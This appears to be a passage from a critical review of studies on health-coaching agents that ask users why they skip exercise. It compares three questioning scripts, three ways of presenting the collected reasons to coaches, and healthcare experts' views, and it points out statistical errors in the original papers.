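The agent could also ask fewer abstract questions and pay more attention to what users say about particular situations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Zihan Chen and Zheng, 2026), a study of AI assistants, offers some support for this. It compared people's stated preferences with their ratings of responses. The relative importance people gave to general qualities did not predict how much a response's length affected their ratings. Their written feedback was more informative, since people who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave less weight to length.

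Rating a chatbot's answers is very different from deciding whether to exercise. Still, the result suggests that an agent may learn more about what to recommend next from John's complaint about wet clothes than from his general ranking of comfort and health.

### Why not just learn from behaviour?

Participants often objected, "Why doesn't the system just learn from my behaviours automatically?" Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the public vaguely believes machine learning can pick up everything. They replied that their agent would not rely mainly on machine learning, and that behaviour does not always reveal things like values.

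The researchers also cite the trade-off they conjecture between privacy, correctness and effort, and say that giving correct support without tracking users or asking them questions is "difficult if not impossible". Participants differed in how much tracking or effort they would accept, and one disliked the feeling that the agent noticed everything. The researchers suspect that the preferred balance also depends on the situation and on how the agent asks.

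The participants' question has slightly more merit than this reply suggests. If John regularly skips exercise on Thursday evenings, the agent can try another day based on his record alone. It needs to ask him why only when the reason would change its advice, for example if he might be tired, bored with the activity or losing interest in the goal. Behavioural data could then help the agent decide when to ask.

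The proposed trade-off also leaves out some drawbacks of asking users questions. An answer about stress or family problems can be as private as a step count, so users who answer questions give up privacy as well as making an effort. Participants' main complaint about questions on values was how the questions made them feel. Answering a yes-or-no question about comfort and health takes almost no effort, but it can still make someone feel guilty.

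A more recent proposal, *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* (2025), warns that repeated questions can cause "negotiation fatigue". It recommends that agents choose the most informative questions and learn from signals such as ignored suggestions. This would save users effort, but recording which suggestions they ignore is itself a mild form of tracking.

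*Vision* (2026), a paper on assistants that act without waiting for a request, proposes giving users more control over the questions they are asked. Users could set an "asking budget", postpone a question or mark situations in which the assistant should not interrupt. The assistant could also explain what a suggestion is based on, for example that the user accepted it on the last three workdays. The user could then correct a wrong assumption without answering regular questions.

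The same paper points out that people sometimes have no fixed preference. If John does not mind whether he swims or cycles on Thursday, asking him more questions will not produce a better answer, and the agent can just pick one of the two.

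## Three ways of asking, and what carers can do with the answers

The focus groups disliked the agent's questions about values, but they had only read conversations written for a fictional user. In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot about their own goals and varied how it asked for their reasons.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 234 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Most (83 per cent) were under 35. Each participant told the chatbot one health goal and three situations in which they might fail to keep to it. The chatbot then discussed one of these situations, chosen at random. It followed one of three fixed scripts, also assigned at random:

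- **Repeated "why" questions:** it asked "What particular factors related to the situation influence your choice?", followed by "Why is it important to you?", "What feeling does it give you?" and "Why is that?" Participants typed their own answers. The script imitates a laddering interview.
- **Set topics:** it asked which social aspects, which contextual aspects and which personal values contributed to the choice, and defined each term. Participants again typed their own answers.
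- **Multiple choice:** it asked the same three questions but offered lists of answers. The options included how often the participant was in touch with the other people involved, the weather, and values such as self-respect.

The chatbot ended by summarising the participant's reasons. Participants rated how accurate and complete the summary was and how good the conversation had been. They also reported shame, guilt and two kinds of pride. Authentic pride comes from a sense of accomplishment, while hubristic pride is closer to arrogance. The main averages were:

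| Measure | Repeated "why" | Set topics | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame (1–5) | 2.66 | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Guilt (1–5) | 3.02 | 2.95 | 2.74 |
| Authentic pride (1–5) | 2.57 | 2.89 | 2.90 |
| Dialogue experience (1–7) | 4.13 | 4.37 | 4.41 |
| Accuracy of summary (1–5) | 4.03 | 4.06 | 3.96 |
| Completeness of summary (1–5) | 4.12 | 4.17 | 3.78 |

Chen and colleagues had predicted that repeated "why" questions would provoke the strongest emotions, because open questions can sound judgemental. Shame and guilt were slightly but not significantly higher with that script. How prone a person was to shame in general predicted both. Authentic pride, however, fell significantly. The researchers suggest that a bare "why" can sound as if the agent doubts that the goal is worthwhile.

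In the emotion results, the text gives the link between proneness and shame a strength of 0.46 and the link with guilt 0.43, while the table swaps these figures. This makes no practical difference, because both links are strong.

The other slip could make the small differences in shame look much larger than they are. The paper gives a "standard deviation" of about 0.1 for each emotion in each group, which would mean that nearly everyone in a group gave the same answer. But the standard deviation across all participants is about 0.9. Dividing 0.9 by the square root of the group size (about 78 people) gives 0.1, so the 0.1 figures are almost certainly standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average.

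The researchers also expected the "why" script to give the worst dialogue experience. It did, but the difference came from participants with a university degree, who rated it 4.02 against 4.42 for set topics. Those with only a high school education slightly preferred the "why" questions, at 4.43 against 4.25. This is no more than a hint, because the two groups had only 17 and 24 people and the pattern appeared only after the researchers merged several levels of education. It is plausible, though, since a question about "contextual aspects" is harder to understand than "why?"

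The last prediction about ratings was that multiple choice would make the summary less accurate and less complete, but only completeness fell. This makes sense, because someone can pick true options even when the list leaves out their main reason.

The article's conclusion attributes the lower completeness to the open "why" questions, and Chen repeats this in the dissertation. But the article's own table contradicts that claim. The "why" script scored 4.12, almost the same as set topics, so a designer who read only the conclusion would drop the wrong format.

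The difference in completeness is also the best supported of the three. The differences in pride and dialogue experience only just pass the usual threshold for significance. The researchers tested many outcomes and let an automatic procedure choose which variables to keep in each analysis, which makes chance findings more likely.

Chen and colleagues did not measure emotions before the conversation, so they can compare the scripts but cannot tell whether any of them made people feel worse than before. The stakes were low, because participants in a paid study were discussing a lapse they expected rather than a real one. Each person had only one conversation, and the chatbot never used the answers to give advice, so the experiment cannot show whether people get used to the questions or whether their answers lead to better support.

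### How often each question uncovers a value

Chen and colleagues expected multiple choice to be best at collecting social aspects, context and values, followed by set topics and then "why" questions. They scored only the typed answers, so they didn't test whether multiple choice was best. People given a list will always pick something, but it may not be a real reason. For example, one participant, asked about missing the gym while ill, selected "contact frequency".

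For the typed answers, the researchers first checked whether each one contained anything the participant had not already said. They then checked whether the new information concerned a social aspect, the context or a value. When the chatbot asked directly about values, 51 per cent of answers contained something new, and 30 per cent of those named a value. The share of all answers that revealed a new value was therefore:

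0.51 × 0.30 ≈ 0.15, or 15 per cent

For "Why is it important to you?", the second question in the "why" script, the figures were 62 and 23 per cent:

0.62 × 0.23 ≈ 0.14, or 14 per cent

So asking for values by name worked hardly any better than asking why something mattered. Chen and colleagues conclude otherwise because they compare the 30 per cent with the 15 per cent average across all four "why" questions. That comparison leaves out the answers that contained nothing new.

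The same calculation for the whole "why" script gives about 27 new mentions of a value per 100 conversations, compared with 15 for the direct question. But the "why" script used four questions to reach that number, and the researchers did not look for values in the answers to the other two set-topic questions.

Asking about set topics had a much clearer advantage for social aspects, such as who else was involved. About 39 per cent of answers to the direct question revealed a social aspect, compared with 5 per cent of answers to the first "why" question.

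These figures understate how much people revealed about their values. If someone had already mentioned family when asked about social aspects, mentioning it again would not count as naming a new value. Even so, most people asked directly for their values did not name a new one.

The final "Why is that?" was the least productive question. Only 27 per cent of the answers to it added anything. Participants may have run out of reasons, or they may not have known what "that" referred to, since the question followed one about feelings.

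### From obstacles to values

Many answers to the "why" questions concerned neither social aspects, context nor values. Chen and colleagues sorted these into seven further topics, then looked at which topics tended to follow which. They used the result to suggest an order for a real conversation:

1. Obstacles, whether personal, such as a health condition, or external, such as a lack of facilities
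2. Priorities and preferences
3. Practical outcomes of the choice
4. Norms and obligations
5. Beliefs
6. Emotional outcomes
7. Values

In an invented conversation, Sarah tells the agent she had no time to run. That is too vague to act on, so the agent asks what took up her evening. She says she got home late from work and wanted to have dinner with her children. The agent asks what would have happened if she had run first, and she says the children would have been in bed by the time she got back. The agent now has good reason to think that family matters to her, without having asked an abstract question about values, and it can suggest a run at lunchtime.

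The order is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. Values made up 43 per cent of the topics that followed a social aspect, but only about four of the roughly 75 people in the "why" group mentioned a social aspect in their first answer. The next question was also always "Why is it important to you?", which prompts people to talk about values whatever they have just said, so the pattern may reflect the script more than how people naturally explain themselves. Researchers would have to compare this order with others to find out.

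Chen and colleagues say that the topics overlap and that the agent should adapt to the user. They suggest asking about lasting obstacles, such as a health condition, when the user first sets up the app, which would shorten later conversations. They have published the data from the experiment, so other researchers can check how many answers each step is based on.

### When a language model asks the questions

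Unlike a fixed script, a language model can follow up on an unexpected answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested this with 30 participants. In one of their two studies, people judged whether a character picking apples in a simple simulation behaved respectfully. The model guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to each person, suggested others they might consider, and asked for their response. It then asked about the case it was least sure of. A model given the whole conversation predicted people's later judgements 9–12 per cent more accurately than one given only their comments on examples. This suggests replacing a vague "Why is that?" with a specific guess that the user can correct. It also suggests that a better test of alignment dialogues is whether the answers help the agent predict what the person will accept.

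Chen and colleagues propose combining their formats by guiding the user with a list of options and then asking an open question. *LadderTeam* (2026) describes a language-model interviewer for software testing that works similarly. It offers four options to establish what the person is talking about before it starts laddering.

A model may not need to ask users about their values. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot about their daily lives for a month, and a model then estimated their values from the messages. Thirteen were convinced afterward that AI can understand human values. Yet the estimates matched participants' questionnaire answers only moderately, and tended to overrate self-direction and underrate tradition. An agent could use such estimates as a starting point, but a user's approval would not prove them accurate.

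Better questioning still has limits. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) describes an interviewer that asks for concrete stories and quotes people's own words in its follow-up questions. The paper concludes that such interviews reveal people's traits but not how they make decisions. For instance, an agent could learn that Sarah cares about her family and still not know whether she will run on Tuesday.

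The conversation can also change the user's answers. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of 200 adults, reports that talking to a language model temporarily shifts people's priorities towards more personal concerns. Participants were discussing other people's dilemmas, so a chat about a missed workout may have a different effect. Still, the result is another reason for an agent to store answers provisionally, and for designers to keep some questions scripted so they can test the wording in advance.

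### What healthcare experts wanted from it

An app could tell a doctor or lifestyle coach why someone skips exercise. Chen and other researchers discussed this idea with five healthcare experts. Four were senior scientists in personalised health, two of whom also worked part-time as healthcare professionals. The fifth was a researcher who applied machine learning to health data.

The experts looked at a storyboard about a patient with type 2 diabetes who stops exercising while his family is visiting. The app asks why and records the reason. A few weeks later, it finds his grandson's birthday in the calendar and tells the GP's assistant how much family means to him. The assistant can then help him plan his meals, and if necessary his medication, around the party.

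The experts thought such an app could fill a gap. They said GPs see these patients only three or four times a year, for about 15 minutes. Doctors rarely explore patients' values because they lack the time and expertise. The experts were most interested in summaries of what the app had learned, but wanted each professional to get only what they needed. For a GP, that means information that affects medical decisions, such as why a patient is not following advice. The storyboard's note about family would probably be more useful to an assistant or coach with time to plan around it.

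They were sceptical about letting the app suggest treatments, and worried about what it would report to the GP. They thought patients should know why the app was collecting information and how others would use it. They also warned that a rigid script could hinder conversations between doctors and patients, which follow no standard path. The session included no patients, who may have their own views about an app that reports on their family life.

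### Full dialogue, list or chart

Doctors and coaches are short of time, so Chen compared three formats for showing them what the app has collected. The online experiment had 94 participants, mostly lay people, who imagined they were advising others on their lifestyle. Each read about eight cases in which someone had failed to keep to a health goal. One group saw the full dialogue between agent and user. Another saw a list that grouped the user's reasons under headings. The third saw an interactive circular chart, in which clicking an icon brought up the same sentences as the list.

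After each case, participants answered a multiple-choice question about the person's reasons and another about what the person would probably do in a similar situation. The results below combine short and long versions of the cases, and the times cover correct answers only.

| Measure | Full dialogue | List | Chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the reasons | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Predicted the behaviour | 54% | 56% | 54% |
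| Time to identify the reasons | 59 seconds | 40 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Perceived usefulness (1–7) | 5.63 | 5.98 | 6.15 |

All three formats did well at conveying the person's reasons, but the full dialogue did best. The list took about a third less time. The chart was the least accurate and not significantly faster than the dialogue, yet people rated it the most useful. When asked to choose between their format and the full dialogue, 61 per cent of the chart group preferred the chart, but only 38 per cent of the list group preferred the list. The chart and the list contained the same sentences, so this difference probably reflects how the chart looked and felt to use. People who preferred the dialogue said it gave them context, while the others liked the quick overview.

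No format helped much with prediction, which is arguably what a coach needs most. Chen reports that longer cases led to better predictions, but this finding is shaky because it appeared only after Chen simplified the statistical model, and the shorter version sometimes did better.

Two of the tables also contradict each other. In one, readers of the full dialogue predicted correctly 62 per cent of the time for long cases and 46 per cent for short ones. The other lists 57 correct predictions for long cases and 75 for short ones. Participants saw roughly equal numbers of each, so the labels in one table are probably swapped.

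The experiment did not include summaries written by a language model, which would now be an obvious option. It also did not include a list with each entry linked to its part of the conversation, which might combine the speed of the list with the context of the dialogue.

Participants who said they knew more about healthy living were worse at identifying the reasons. Chen suspects they were overconfident and read less carefully. If so, professional coaches could make the same mistake and do worse than the lay readers did.
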